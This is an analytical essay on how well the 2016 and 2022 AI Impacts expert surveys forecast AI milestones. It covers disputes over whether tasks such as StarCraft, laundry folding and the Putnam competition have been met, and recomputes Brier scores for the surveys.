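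For 24 tasks the comparison needs neither rounding nor curve-fitting, because one of the three dates respondents gave was exactly ten years.

| Tasks, by fixed-probabilities answer | Number | Expected by mid-2026, fixed-probabilities | Expected by mid-2026, fixed-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% date of ten years | 6 | 5.40 | 3.05 |
| Median date of ten years | 15 | 7.50 | 6.35 |
| 10% date of ten years | 3 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
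| Total | 24 | 13.20 | 9.66 |

Most of the disagreement is about the six tasks in the first row: phone banking, StarCraft, Atari after 20 minutes' play, laundry, sorting and factoid questions. People who gave dates (the fixed-probabilities group) were nearly certain that all six would be feasible by mid-2026, while people who gave probabilities (the fixed-years group) expected about half to be. If five or six were feasible by then, the fixed-probabilities answers have the smaller squared error on these tasks. If three or fewer were, the fixed-years answers have the smaller error. If exactly four were, the result depends on which four.

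Six tasks can't settle which question is better in general, but they test this more directly than arguing about which wording feels more natural. Judging the result also requires waiting the same extra year, because a task that nobody has demonstrated by December 2026 may still have been feasible in June.

### The later rounds

The 2022 round asked about the same 32 tasks. In Alexander's list of median dates, one task falls in 2024, four in 2025, one in mid-2026, 16 in 2027 and the other ten from 2028 to 2037. Six predictions therefore fall due by the end of this year, and 22 by the end of next year.

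These dates were calculated by adding the median wait to 2022, but the survey went out in the middle of that year. The wait of four and a half years for factoid questions therefore ends around the start of 2027 rather than in mid-2026. In early December 2026, the strict count is five, as is the count with Levermore's allowance. The 16 tasks dated 2027 all had a wait of exactly five years, so they fall due around mid-2027, or mid-2028 with the allowance.

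The two rounds will thus produce 15 results in mid-2026 and 16 in mid-2027. Eight tasks appear in both batches, including speech transcription, LEGO and the fake song by a particular artist, so an unexpected result on any of these will count for or against both surveys.

Grace and colleagues chart the task medians for the 2023 round. They state that several tasks had at least an even chance of being achieved by 2028, and that 33 of the 39 had at least an even chance within ten years. By December 2026, only predictions with a median wait of about three years or less could have fallen due, or about two years with the allowance. Most of these predictions will fall due between 2027 and 2033.

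The problem with the 2024 round is that its data were collected in December 2024 but not published until September 2026, when they were more than 18 months old, according to Portfolio. In October 2025, the AI Impacts FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon". The 2023 results took about three months, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) was reporting them by the end of January 2024.

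The shortest forecasts lost most of their value because of the delay. A median forecast of one year came due nine months before the public could read it, and a two-year forecast had three months left. Officials and firms could not have acted on the first, and had little time to act on the second.

The delay matters less for scoring, because respondents gave their answers in 2024 and could not revise them afterwards. But the analysts chose how to clean and combine the data when some outcomes were already visible. There is no sign that the outcomes influenced these choices, and keeping the questions and methods nearly the same each time leaves less room for such influence. Still, a forecast that anyone could read before the event is easier to trust than one that appears afterwards, and publishing the raw medians soon after fieldwork would remove the doubt with little effort.

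### What stays out of reach

The median dates for human-level AI are still far off. The earliest for HLMI, from the 2024 round, is 2042, which is 16 years away, and the earliest for FAOL is 2098. These forecasts are in the same position as the five tasks at year 8. If HLMI arrives in 2035, the median dates from all four rounds will have been too late, but none of them can be shown to be too early before 2042.

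The 10% dates come sooner. According to Grace and colleagues, the 2016 forecast for HLMI reaches 10% in 2025, the 2022 forecast in 2029 and the 2023 forecast in 2027. HLMI did not arrive by 2025, but this is almost no evidence about the 2016 forecast's accuracy, because the forecast gave it only a 10% chance. Missing the other two dates as well would add little, because all three forecasts are about the same event.

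One advantage of the FAOL question is that respondents first gave dates for four specific jobs. In 2016 the median date for automating truck driving was ten years away, and the half of respondents asked about fixed years also gave it a 50% chance within ten years. Truck driving is the only one of the four jobs whose median date has passed. The ten-year probabilities for the other three have also fallen due, but they were lower: 30% for retail salespeople, 5% for surgeons and 0% for AI researchers. The next median date is for retail salespeople, at 13.5 years, or about the end of 2029, followed by surgeons in 2046.

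## Deciding whether a milestone has been reached

Forecasts about truck driving can be scored only after someone decides whether machines could do it by 2026. Forecasters call this decision resolution. Resolving a question about an election takes minutes, but most of the tasks in the ESPAI require debate, and careful people can read the same question and disagree about the answer.

Grace and colleagues asked about every 2016 task again in 2022 and 2023, whether or not they thought AI had already done it, so the surveys contain no official list of the tasks AI has achieved.

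### Why feasibility is hard to judge

The survey's definition of "feasible" is about what labs could do within a year, while the evidence is about what they have done.

A demonstration shows that the task was feasible somewhat earlier. For the five milestones that Alexander credits to ChatGPT, he says the right answer in summer 2022 was "three months", because OpenAI released the chatbot soon after the survey closed. Under the survey's definition, the right answer was zero, because a lab about to release such a system could already build one in under a year.

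The lack of a demonstration is harder to interpret, since a lab may have succeeded and not announced it, or never tried. *Forecasting AI Progress* also raises the possibility that by 2022 models could already do language tasks such as writing the history essay or reading a passage aloud like a voice actor, but its authors knew of nobody who had run the tests that the milestones describe.

The lack of a demonstration is stronger evidence that a task is infeasible if labs would be likely to demonstrate the ability once they had it. Suppose a grader gives a task a 50% chance of being feasible, then finds no demonstration. If labs would have demonstrated a feasible task 90% of the time, the chance falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If they would have done so only 20% of the time, it falls to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. Phone banking is probably close to the first case, since banks would pay for it.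 Angry Birds is closer to the second, because a lab would gain very little from beating people at a 2009 mobile game.

Levermore dealt with this by counting only public achievements, and acknowledged that the total was probably too low. When asked how many more tasks the top labs could have managed by early 2023 if they had started a year before, Levermore gave a 40–50% chance that they would have achieved two of these four: Angry Birds, laundry, Atari after 20 minutes' play, and Go with limited practice. Levermore had thought about this for less than 15 minutes and put little weight on it. Unlike the main count, however, it estimates what the survey asked about.

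### The two gradings of 2023

Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. Alexander, who used three judges, marked 11 as achieved in his first table. The lists are identical except for the high school history essay, which only Alexander counted.

Agreement on 31 of 32 tasks looks like strong evidence that the list is easy to grade. But the two had compared notes, and before they did so they disagreed about at least five tasks:

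- **StarCraft.** Levermore had counted this as met and dropped it after Alexander objected.
- **Explaining a machine's moves in a game.** Levermore had counted this as not met. Alexander pointed to Meta's Diplomacy-playing system and to ChatGPT's commentary on its own chess moves, and Levermore changed the verdict after trying ChatGPT on Scrabble.
- **Transcribing speech.** Alexander had planned to mark this as not met, but had misremembered the question as being about the best human transcribers. It asks about a typical human.
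- **Translation.** Alexander thought a few quick tests of ChatGPT were enough to count it. Levermore had asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they were better than AI at translating web pages. Alexander accepted Levermore's verdict but remained unsure.
- **The history essay.** Levermore had found a teacher who gave two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or less. Alexander then found better essays from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and Levermore agreed that these were good enough, but left the verdict alone because Bing's system came out after the cut-off date.

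So the one remaining difference is about the cut-off date, and has little to do with essays.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two graders, shows how much the discussion raised agreement. It is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the share of cases on which the graders agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Here *c* is 56%. After the discussion, *a* was 97% and kappa was 0.93. If the five disagreements were the only ones, *a* was 84% before the discussion and kappa was 0.65. The later verdicts are probably better, because both graders corrected real mistakes, but the earlier kappa better indicates how much two people working separately would agree.

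Even a single grader can be inconsistent. Alexander's first table dates video from a new angle to 2021 and speech transcription to 2022. His second table, which compares the same achievements with the 2022 forecasts, marks neither as achieved, so the total falls from 11 to nine. If the second table is right, the number of tasks achieved earlier than forecast in 2016 should be four rather than six.

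A third grading, in *Forecasting AI Progress*, differs much more. It counts two of the 2016 milestones as met by January 2022: poker, by a system called Pluribus, and Atari, by DeepMind's Agent57. Alexander's first table lists four by that date: poker, grouping unseen objects, video and Python code. Only poker is on both lists. Both of the 2023 gradings mark the Atari task as not met. Agent57 beat the human benchmark on the 57 games that researchers normally use, but the survey question covers "all Atari games", and Atari's console had hundreds.

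### Clauses about methods and people

Several questions restrict how a machine may do the task. The Python question is about writing code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, when the system is given only a specification of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked on the later surveys at AI Impacts, argued that neither this milestone nor the one about sorting long lists had been reached, because the wording called for a particular kind of system. Language models have seen far more than the Python question allows, because they learn from public code, which includes many quicksort programs.

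Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives when someone sets it the task, whatever it saw in training. The StarCraft question uses the word this way. The system is "given a video of the screen" while it plays, but nobody takes that to rule out training on other data. This is a reasonable reading of the Python question, though the word "only" counts against it. It would be odd to insist that the system receive only a specification and a few examples if it could already have memorised the answer.

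On sorting, Stein-Perlman still thought language models should not count, but deferred to Levermore, whose evidence was a different kind of program. It sorted up to a billion numbers more than three times as fast as a standard library routine. But speed alone doesn't show that the program meets the AI Impacts criterion, which requires a system that *learns* to sort lists much longer than any it trained on, "without being given the form of the solution". A strict grader could therefore reject both tasks, which would reduce Levermore's total to eight.

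The human side of the comparison causes just as much trouble. The phone banking question requires a system to be as good as "human operators", but doesn't specify which operators or how to measure annoyance. Other questions name a standard, such as a typical human for transcription or a fluent but untrained bilingual for translation, but no test for meeting it. For transcription, Levermore relied on OpenAI's report that its Whisper system came very close to professional transcribers in English. Professionals are a higher standard than the question sets, but the question also requires a noisy room and a variety of accents. One person who tried Whisper on a noisy recording thought it did worse than a typical listener would.

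Short labels make it harder to judge whether a milestone has been reached. Alexander's table describes AI folding laundry "as well as the best humans", but the survey asks only that it match the median clothing-store employee. Levermore's table uses the label "Generate video from a photograph" for a task that starts from a video and requires a 3D model of the scene. Neither label proves that the grader applied the wrong standard, but anyone checking the verdicts from the tables alone would apply the wrong one.

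### Six tasks under their exact wording

The table gives the median date from 2016 and the words each verdict depends on. "Unresolved" means the evidence does not settle the question as AI Impacts worded it.

| Task | 2016 median date | Deciding words | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | mid-2021 | "given a video of the screen" | Unresolved, probably feasible |
| Angry Birds | mid-2020 | "better than the best human players" | Unresolved, probably feasible |
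| Laundry | end of 2021 | "as fast as" | Unresolved |
| Song by a named singer | mid-2026 | "can't distinguish" | Unresolved |
| Putnam competition | 2051 | "as well as the best human entrants" | Met |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | "including generating the theorems" | Proving met, the rest disputed |

**StarCraft.** The system has to beat the best human StarCraft 2 players at least half the time. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server in 2019, but *Forecasting AI Progress* notes that it did not beat the very best. Levermore first took "the best human players" to mean professionals, whom AlphaStar beat more than half the time, but then decided that it meant the few at the very top.

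*Forecasting AI Progress* describes AlphaStar as using video input, but others who looked into the question say it did not take the pixels on the screen as input. If they are right, AlphaStar would have failed the test even if it had won every game. However, DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act, to make the contest fairer, and the survey has no such limit. A faster version, with a second program to turn the picture into the data AlphaStar used, might well have passed years ago. This is a good argument that a lab could pass the test, but it does not demonstrate it.

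The **Angry Birds** milestone requires an AI to play new levels better than the best human players. Its 90% date passed in mid-2022, but all the gradings list it as not met. Levermore thinks the main reason is that no major lab has seriously tried. Academic groups, which have much less computing power, usually win the annual Angry Birds AI competition. In 2021 the organisers instead suspected that the challenge was not yet feasible, because deep learning is poorly suited to a game in which the system gets only video.

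The competition's rules may be stricter than the survey's. AI Impacts mentions the competition "for context", and the milestone does not limit the system to video, so a program that read the positions of the blocks directly could count. Given how far AI has come since 2021, a leading lab could probably do this within a year. If so, the task is feasible even if nobody does it.

**Laundry.** The robot has to fold clothes "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". A video of a robot folding a shirt is weak evidence, since the shirt may have started out flat and the video may be sped up. A grader needs a timed trial on a mixed pile of clothes, and the same trial for a sample of shop workers to find out how fast the median employee is. Both 2023 gradings mark the task as not met. Speed is the requirement most likely to keep it unmet, and adding computers can't always make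 a robot faster, as it can a game-playing program.

**A song by a named singer.** The machine has to produce a song that "experienced listeners can't distinguish" from a new one by a particular artist, with Taylor Swift as the survey's example. Software can now generate whole songs and imitate a singer's voice, so the dispute is about the standard the song must meet. Swift is only an example, and an artist with a plainer style or a less familiar voice would be much easier to fake. It is also unclear how much a person may contribute. The Top 40 question requires the system to output the complete song as an audio file, but this one has no such rule, so a song written by a person and sung in a cloned voice might count.

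The phrase "can't distinguish" also creates a statistical problem, because failing to find a difference counts as reaching the milestone, and a small enough test will nearly always fail to find one. If listeners make 100 independent guesses and get 55 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%, which is consistent both with pure guessing and with being right almost two times in three. Whoever runs the test has to set its size and pass mark beforehand.

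The **Putnam competition** is an annual mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, with 12 problems in six hours. Grace and colleagues note that a review of AI benchmarks in April 2024 still found machines behind people at competition mathematics, but that three months later DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems have since gone well beyond that level, and the best now do mathematics harder than anything in the Putnam. The task is therefore feasible, 25 years before its median forecast date. Exactly when it became feasible is unclear, because the wording does not specify whether the six-hour limit applies to machines or how much computing power they may use.

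**Publishable theorems.** The survey's milestone is a system that can "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". Machines can clearly prove hard theorems, since by December 2026 they had settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But proving a famous conjecture, however hard, does not meet the last condition, because a person had already stated the conjecture. Choosing what to prove is a separate ability, which requires picking out the few true statements interesting enough for a journal from the endless supply a computer can produce.

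"Routinely" and "autonomously" are also open to interpretation, since the amount of human guidance has varied between results. "Today" is slightly ambiguous too, because it refers to journal standards in 2016 in the 2016 survey, but to those of 2022 or 2023 in the later rounds, which kept the same wording. A grader who thinks a system has to find its own subject will still mark this task as open, while one who considers that clause a detail will say that AI met it about 40 years early.

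These verdicts give a rough minimum for the number of milestones reached on the list. Levermore and Alexander agreed that 11 tasks had been achieved, once they allowed for the Bing essays, and adding the Putnam makes 12. Reading the Python and sorting tasks strictly lowers the total to 10. The true number is almost certainly higher, because several language tasks, such as translation, were borderline in early 2023, and AI has had nearly four years of progress on them since.

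### Milestones that are easier to resolve

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They asked when AI would have "achieved and made public" each milestone, and dropped the question of feasibility. They consulted AI researchers about new milestones, and chose ones that had clear, easily understood criteria, fell within AI researchers' expertise, and would be important evidence about progress. One was for an autonomous system to beat the best human team in the final of a hacking contest at the DEF CON conference. Another was for a robot to assemble an IKEA chair correctly, faster than the median human, using the standard instructions.

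They also tightened some of the old wording. A song now had to reach the US Top 40, whereas in 2016 it only had to be good enough to do so. The Angry Birds system had to win a named event, the competition's "Man vs Machine Challenge". The fixed-years question asked about one, five and ten years instead of 10, 20 and 50, so some forecasts could be checked after only a year.

The drawback is that the forecast now depends partly on what people choose to do. A song may miss the Top 40 because no label promotes it, and no system will ever win the Angry Birds event if no strong lab enters. Respondents have to predict these choices as well as the technology, which the authors say should make them less certain. The authors also concede that they could not make every milestone important, easy to understand and resolvable. The laundry, Putnam and theorem questions kept their old descriptions and most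 of the ambiguities in them.

Even so, the change was a good one, because a grader can find out whether a song was in the Top 40 but can only guess whether an unreleased one would have been. After grading the 2016 list, Levermore also recommended asking what has happened instead of what is feasible. Benchmark questions, such as those in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, are even easier to grade because a published score settles them.

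### What a sound procedure needs

The most useful step is to write the criteria before anyone knows the outcome. For each task, they should name the human comparison group, the number of trials, what the system may see and train on, how much a person may help, and the last date on which evidence counts. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a set of predictions for a single year, fits much of this into one sentence when it predicts that AI will play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The prediction rules out special fine-tuning and requires that the scaffold, the software that connects the model to the game, give no more help than a named existing example. A grader still has to find out how well a typical ten-year-old plays, but the wording settles most other disputes in advance.

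It is too late to do this properly for the 2016 survey, but doing it now would still be of some use. The extra year for the fifteen tasks with a median date of mid-2026 runs until mid-2027, so someone could still publish criteria for those tasks before then. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades the predictions of a well-known essay on AI, uses another method that can still be used at this stage. It states alongside each verdict what evidence would reverse it. If the 2023 gradings had included this, a reader could now update them without repeating the work.

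Several judges should then grade each task separately and publish their verdicts before discussing them. Alexander reports that all three of his judges agreed about poker, and readers need to know how many agreed on every task. Discussion is still useful, since it revealed a misremembered question and two weak verdicts in 2023, but it hides how uncertain the first answers were. AI models could do some of the grading cheaply, and *Hurtling through 2026* used two of them for much of its grading. Their verdicts would need to be checked against those of human judges, particularly on questions about how good AI models are.

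For questions about whether a task is feasible, judges should record both whether anyone has publicly done it and how likely it is that a leading lab could. For StarCraft, they might record "no" and 90%. Scoring the forecasts against both answers would show whether a result depends on how judges treat the lack of a public demonstration.

Finally, some questions will have no answer, for example because nobody ran the necessary test or because the judges disagree about what the words mean. Graders usually declare such questions void and leave them out of the score. They need to set the rule for this in advance, and voiding questions can itself bias the score. Suppose AI has demonstrably done eight of 20 tasks, or 40%. If the graders void four of the other twelve because no lab tried them, the rate rises to 50%, although AI has done nothing new. Graders should therefore report three scores,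 one without the void questions, one counting them all as met, and one counting them all as not met. If the three scores are close, the disputed wording doesn't matter much. If they are far apart, the forecasts for those tasks have not yet been tested, and a few blind listening tests or timed laundry trials would be more useful than more argument about the wording.

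## How the 2016 and 2022 predictions scored

Levermore's verdicts, several of which are disputed, gave the 2016 survey a score of 0.21, on a scale where 0 is perfect and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. Levermore called this fairly good. Three months later, Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 rounds and concluded that the first group of experts had done astonishingly well and the second terribly. Both published their tables, and redoing the calculations makes the 2016 group look more ordinary and suggests that the two groups differed less than Alexander thought.

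### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Forecasters can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Discrimination is the degree to which they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some city. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Another forecaster says "60%" before every wet day and "40%" before every dry one. This forecaster discriminates perfectly between wet and dry days but is badly calibrated, because it rains 100% of the time after a "60%" and 0% of the time after a "40%".

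The Brier score combines the two. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of predictions, *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% has a squared error of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 either way.

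Forecasters minimize their expected squared error by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Only the second term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

### Where the 0.21 comes from

AI Impacts' respondents gave the years by which each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. To get a single probability for each task at five and a half years, Levermore took the highest of the three probabilities whose median date had passed, and used 10% for the few tasks where none had. This puts 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50%, and one, poker, at 90%.

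| Stated probability | Tasks | Achieved by February 2023 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.2125.

To judge whether this score was good, Levermore altered the forecasts and scored them again. Some versions made every date later or sooner by the same factor. Another randomly swapped the forecasts between tasks, so that laundry might get the dates for poker. All these versions scored worse than the original, which Levermore took as slight evidence that the experts had got both the overall speed of progress and the order of the tasks about right.

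The second column of figures below applies Levermore's stated rounding rule, with its minimum of 10%, to every version.

| Version of the forecasts | Levermore's score | Score with a 10% minimum throughout |
|---|---|---|
| All dates 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All dates 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Original | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| All dates 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| All dates 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |
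| Shuffled between tasks | 0.31 | 0.27 on average |

The original still scores best, but by a smaller margin. Levermore's two "later" figures match the table only if tasks that had not reached their 10% date are given a probability of 0%, which adds a full point of squared error for each one that AI then achieved. The reason the "sooner" figures differ is less clear.

The shuffled score of 0.31 came from a single random shuffle and was worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is 0.27. About 11% of shuffles score at least as well as the experts did, so experts who knew nothing about which tasks would come first would have had about the same chance of scoring this well.

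### A constant forecast does almost as well

In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of Levermore's post, one reader objected that 0.21 was not much better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Levermore replied that picking at random among 10%, 50% and 90% would have scored 0.36, and the reader withdrew the comment. Levermore's arithmetic is right, but the reader's objection had merit. Random guessing is a very weak baseline, since a person who knows nothing about AI would beat it by giving everything the same moderate probability.

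The best constant forecast gives every task a probability of 31%, the share that AI went on to achieve (10 of 32). It scores 0.215, compared with 0.2125 for the experts.

Nobody in 2016 could have known that the share would be 31%. But the exact figure matters little, since any constant forecast between 19% and 43% scores below 0.23. The experts beat all of these forecasts, by 0.002 to 0.017.

A standard identity shows why the margin is so small. If *n* is the number of tasks given the probability *f*, *s* is the share of those that AI achieved, and *b* is the share of all tasks that it achieved, then:

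Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*f* − *s*)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*s* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

The sums run over the three groups of tasks. The first term, calibration error, raises the score, and the second, discrimination, lowers it. The last term depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every forecaster. It equals the score of the best constant forecast.

| Stated probability | Share achieved | Calibration error | Discrimination |
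|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.0169 | 0.0029 |
| 50% | 43% | 0.0011 | 0.0029 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.0003 | 0.0148 |
| Total | 31% | 0.0183 | 0.0206 |

The score is therefore 0.0183 − 0.0206 + 0.2148 = 0.2125. The experts lost almost all of what they gained by telling tasks apart, because they gave a 10% chance to a group of tasks of which AI achieved 25%.

The poker prediction accounts for 72% of the discrimination. Without it, the experts score 0.219 on the other 31 tasks, and the best constant forecast scores 0.206. The experts predicted poker well, but one success can't show that they are good at ranking tasks.

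### How much one verdict matters

If a task was given a 10% chance and a grader changes its verdict from "not achieved" to "achieved", the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the overall score. Changing the verdict on a task given a 50% chance doesn't affect the score.

This explains a correction that Levermore made soon after publishing. According to the LessWrong copy of the post, the score went from 0.19 to 0.21 after new verdicts on two tasks, StarCraft and explaining a machine's moves in a game. The forecast for StarCraft was 50%, so the entire change came from the other task.

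| Verdicts | Achieved | Experts | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's first version | 10 | 0.188 | 0.215 |
| Levermore's corrected version | 10 | 0.213 | 0.215 |
| Corrected, and counting the history essay | 11 | 0.238 | 0.226 |
| Corrected, and rejecting Python and sorting | 8 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

All four sets of verdicts are defensible readings of the same evidence, but the experts win clearly on the first, win barely on the second, lose on the third and tie on the fourth.

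Because three-quarters of the forecasts were at 10%, the experts generally score better when the grading is stricter. Levermore's 90% interval runs from seven tasks achieved to fifteen. If every changed verdict fell on a task forecast at 10%, the score would be 0.14 with seven achieved and 0.34 with fifteen. The score of 0.21 alone doesn't show how much of it comes from the forecasts and how much from the grading.

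### Rounding down, and interpolation

Levermore warned that rounding made the experts seem more cautious than they were. For example, respondents gave Angry Birds a 50% chance by year four and a 90% chance by year six. They must have thought the chance was well above 50% at five and a half years, but Levermore's rule counts it as 50%. The rounded probabilities across the list add up to 6.8 expected achievements, while Levermore's rough estimate, made by eye, was about nine.

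Interpolation removes most of this bias. The simplest kind draws straight lines between the stated points, starting from zero at the time of the survey. For Angry Birds, the cut-off falls three-quarters of the way from year four to year six, which gives a probability of 80%. Most of the fifteen tasks with a median of ten years rise from 10% to 14%. The probabilities then add up to 9.2, close to the ten tasks that Levermore counted as achieved.

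The interpolated Brier score is 0.216, slightly worse than the rounded one and just behind the best constant forecast, although Levermore guessed that the shortcuts had made the score 5–10% worse. Interpolation raises the probabilities of tasks that AI failed to do as well as those it did. For Angry Birds alone, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.64.

The experts estimated closely how many tasks AI would achieve by early 2023, but predicted poorly which ones. On average, they gave a 37% chance to the ten tasks it achieved and 25% to the 22 it didn't. Without poker, the average for the achieved tasks falls to 31%. If the interpolated probabilities had been correct, the expected score would have been about 0.15.

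Levermore's main comparison still holds with interpolation, at least on these verdicts. Moving every date 1.5 times later gives 0.23, and moving them 1.5 times sooner gives 0.25. But if a grader counted three more of the tasks at 14% as achieved, which is well inside Levermore's interval, the version with sooner dates would beat the original. The evidence that the experts had the overall pace right is therefore quite fragile.

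### Why these are not 32 separate tests

Levermore noted that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Interpolating the experts' forecasts gives an expected 3.3 achievements among the seven game-playing tasks, but AI achieved only one, poker. It achieved five of seven tasks in writing, answering questions and coding, compared with an expected 1.7. The forecast total was nearly right because these two large errors mostly cancelled.

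This grouping comes from looking at the results, so it is not a confirmed pattern, but it does show how few events the score depends on. Five of the ten achievements (simple Python code, factoid questions, open-ended questions, questions with no agreed answer, and explaining moves in a game) came from one advance, large language models. Four of those tasks had forecasts of 10% and one had a forecast of 50%. If that advance had come three years later and nothing else had changed, the score would have improved by four times 0.025, from 0.21 to 0.11.

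A single misjudgment about language models therefore worsens a forecaster's Brier score four times, and any margin of error that assumes independent results will be too narrow. The 11% figure for shuffled forecasts has the same weakness.

### Alexander's comparison of the two rounds

Alexander compared each median date with the year he judged that AI had first done the task, but didn't calculate a Brier score. For the 2016 round, he counted six tasks that came earlier than the median date and six that came later, and took this to mean that the experts had no consistent bias. He was most impressed by their prediction of 2023 for the history essay, which was the year he counted it as done.

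The dates in Alexander's table actually seem to show eight late tasks. AI had still not done five of them after their median dates had passed (phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari after 20 minutes' play, and laundry), and it did the other three between six months and a year late. The difference hardly matters for the question of bias, because more early results could still come in. His claim that the wrong forecasts were only slightly wrong is harder to accept. The median forecast for all six early tasks was ten years, and AI did them four or five years sooner.

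For the 2022 round, Alexander counted nine tasks that AI achieved earlier than predicted and none that it achieved later. This count is weak evidence, because no task could have been late by then. Some individual predictions are stronger evidence against the respondents' accuracy. They predicted that AI would take five years to win at poker, although a program had beaten champions in 2019. They also predicted three years for grouping unseen objects and for writing simple Python code, both of which Alexander dates to 2021.

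These questions were about the present, so censoring can't explain the errors. In the respondents' defence, someone who sees an already solved problem on a list of future achievements may assume that the question means something harder. Grace and colleagues deliberately kept such tasks on the list. Respondents could answer zero, and a few did, but the survey gave no hint that zero was a sensible answer.

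Alexander tested this defence with the five tasks he credits to ChatGPT. Nobody had publicly done them when the respondents answered, so these were not trick questions. The median predicted waits were still five, four, five, ten and nine years, similar to those for the other tasks.

This control is clever, but it provides slightly less evidence than it seems to. The five waits match, in order, the five tasks that his table dates to 2022. The first is sorting long lists, which Levermore credited to a specialised sorting algorithm, not a language model. The other four all depend on a system that can answer questions in fluent English, so they come close to being one observation, though they are still good evidence that the 2022 respondents did not expect ChatGPT.

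The poker answer has another innocent explanation besides the trick-question defence. AI Impacts assigns tasks at random, so many of the respondents who were asked about poker probably worked on something else and had never heard of the program that won. Others may have read the Python question as strictly as some graders did, and thought that nobody had met its requirements. Researchers can reasonably be unaware of progress in other subfields, but this is still a problem for anyone using the survey, which relies on respondents knowing roughly what AI can already do.

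### Was the first group really better?

Alexander thought the 2022 group had done so much worse than the 2016 group that the 2016 result might have been luck. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, but AI Impacts recruited both groups from the same two conferences by the same rule, so a sharp fall in forecasting ability would be surprising.

Alexander had already rejected one possible defense of the 2016 group, the idea that progress was predictable until mid-2022 and then stopped being so. In a comment on Levermore's post, Alexander argued that ChatGPT was part of what the 2016 experts had got right.

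His own table only partly supports him. He credits ChatGPT with five of the tasks. The 2016 experts predicted two of them for 2021, a year too early, and the other three (open-ended questions, questions with no agreed answer, and explaining moves) for 2026, four years too late. The 2022 experts predicted all five too late, and their errors were larger. Language models surprised both groups, and the 2016 group looks better largely because some of its predictions were too early and others too late.

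The two rounds scored about the same on discrimination. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks that the 2022 experts thought would come soonest and the ones that AI had achieved. The simplest calculation from his table, correlating each task's median predicted wait with whether AI had done it, gives 0.18 for 2022. The same calculation with Levermore's verdicts gives 0.24 for 2016. With 32 tasks, chance alone often produces correlations of this size. Angry Birds had the shortest predicted wait in 2022 and the second shortest in 2016, but no AI had done it at the time of either grading.

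If neither group could rank the tasks well, the apparent difference between them comes mostly from when they were surveyed. In 2016, typical answers were five or ten years, which happened to fall before and after the language-model boom. In 2022, almost any answer longer than a few months was too late for the tasks that language models would soon be able to do.

### Do the dates just slide?

Alexander's explanation for this starts with Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, who noticed that forecasts of human-level AI always seemed to put it about 30 years away. A date 30 years away is soon enough to interest people but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to it.

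Something similar might happen with smaller tasks. A researcher who thinks a task is hard but that people are making progress may give the same number of years whenever the question is asked. If that number is six, a respondent in 2016 says 2022 and a respondent in 2022 says 2028. If AI then does the task in 2023, the first forecast will look much more accurate than the second, although neither respondent knew anything about the date.

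To test this, Alexander compared the median dates from the two rounds, which were six years apart. A group with a fixed opinion about the date would not move it at all, while a group that always gave the same wait would move it by six years. The median task moved three years later, so he placed the experts halfway between the two. (The mean was only about one year, because three distant tasks moved much closer: publishable theorems by 29 years, the Putnam competition by 24 and the bestselling novel by 14.)

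The median slip was five and a half years for the nine tasks whose 2016 median dates had already arrived by the summer of 2022, and one year for the other 23.

The median forecast should also move somewhat later when early dates pass without success, and the 2016 answers show by how much. For assembling LEGO, respondents gave a 10% chance by year five, 50% by year ten and 90% by year fifteen. Straight-line interpolation puts the chance of success within six years at 18%. If AI had not succeeded by then, half of the remaining 82% would fall before about year eleven. The new median would therefore be 2027, the same year the 2022 respondents gave.

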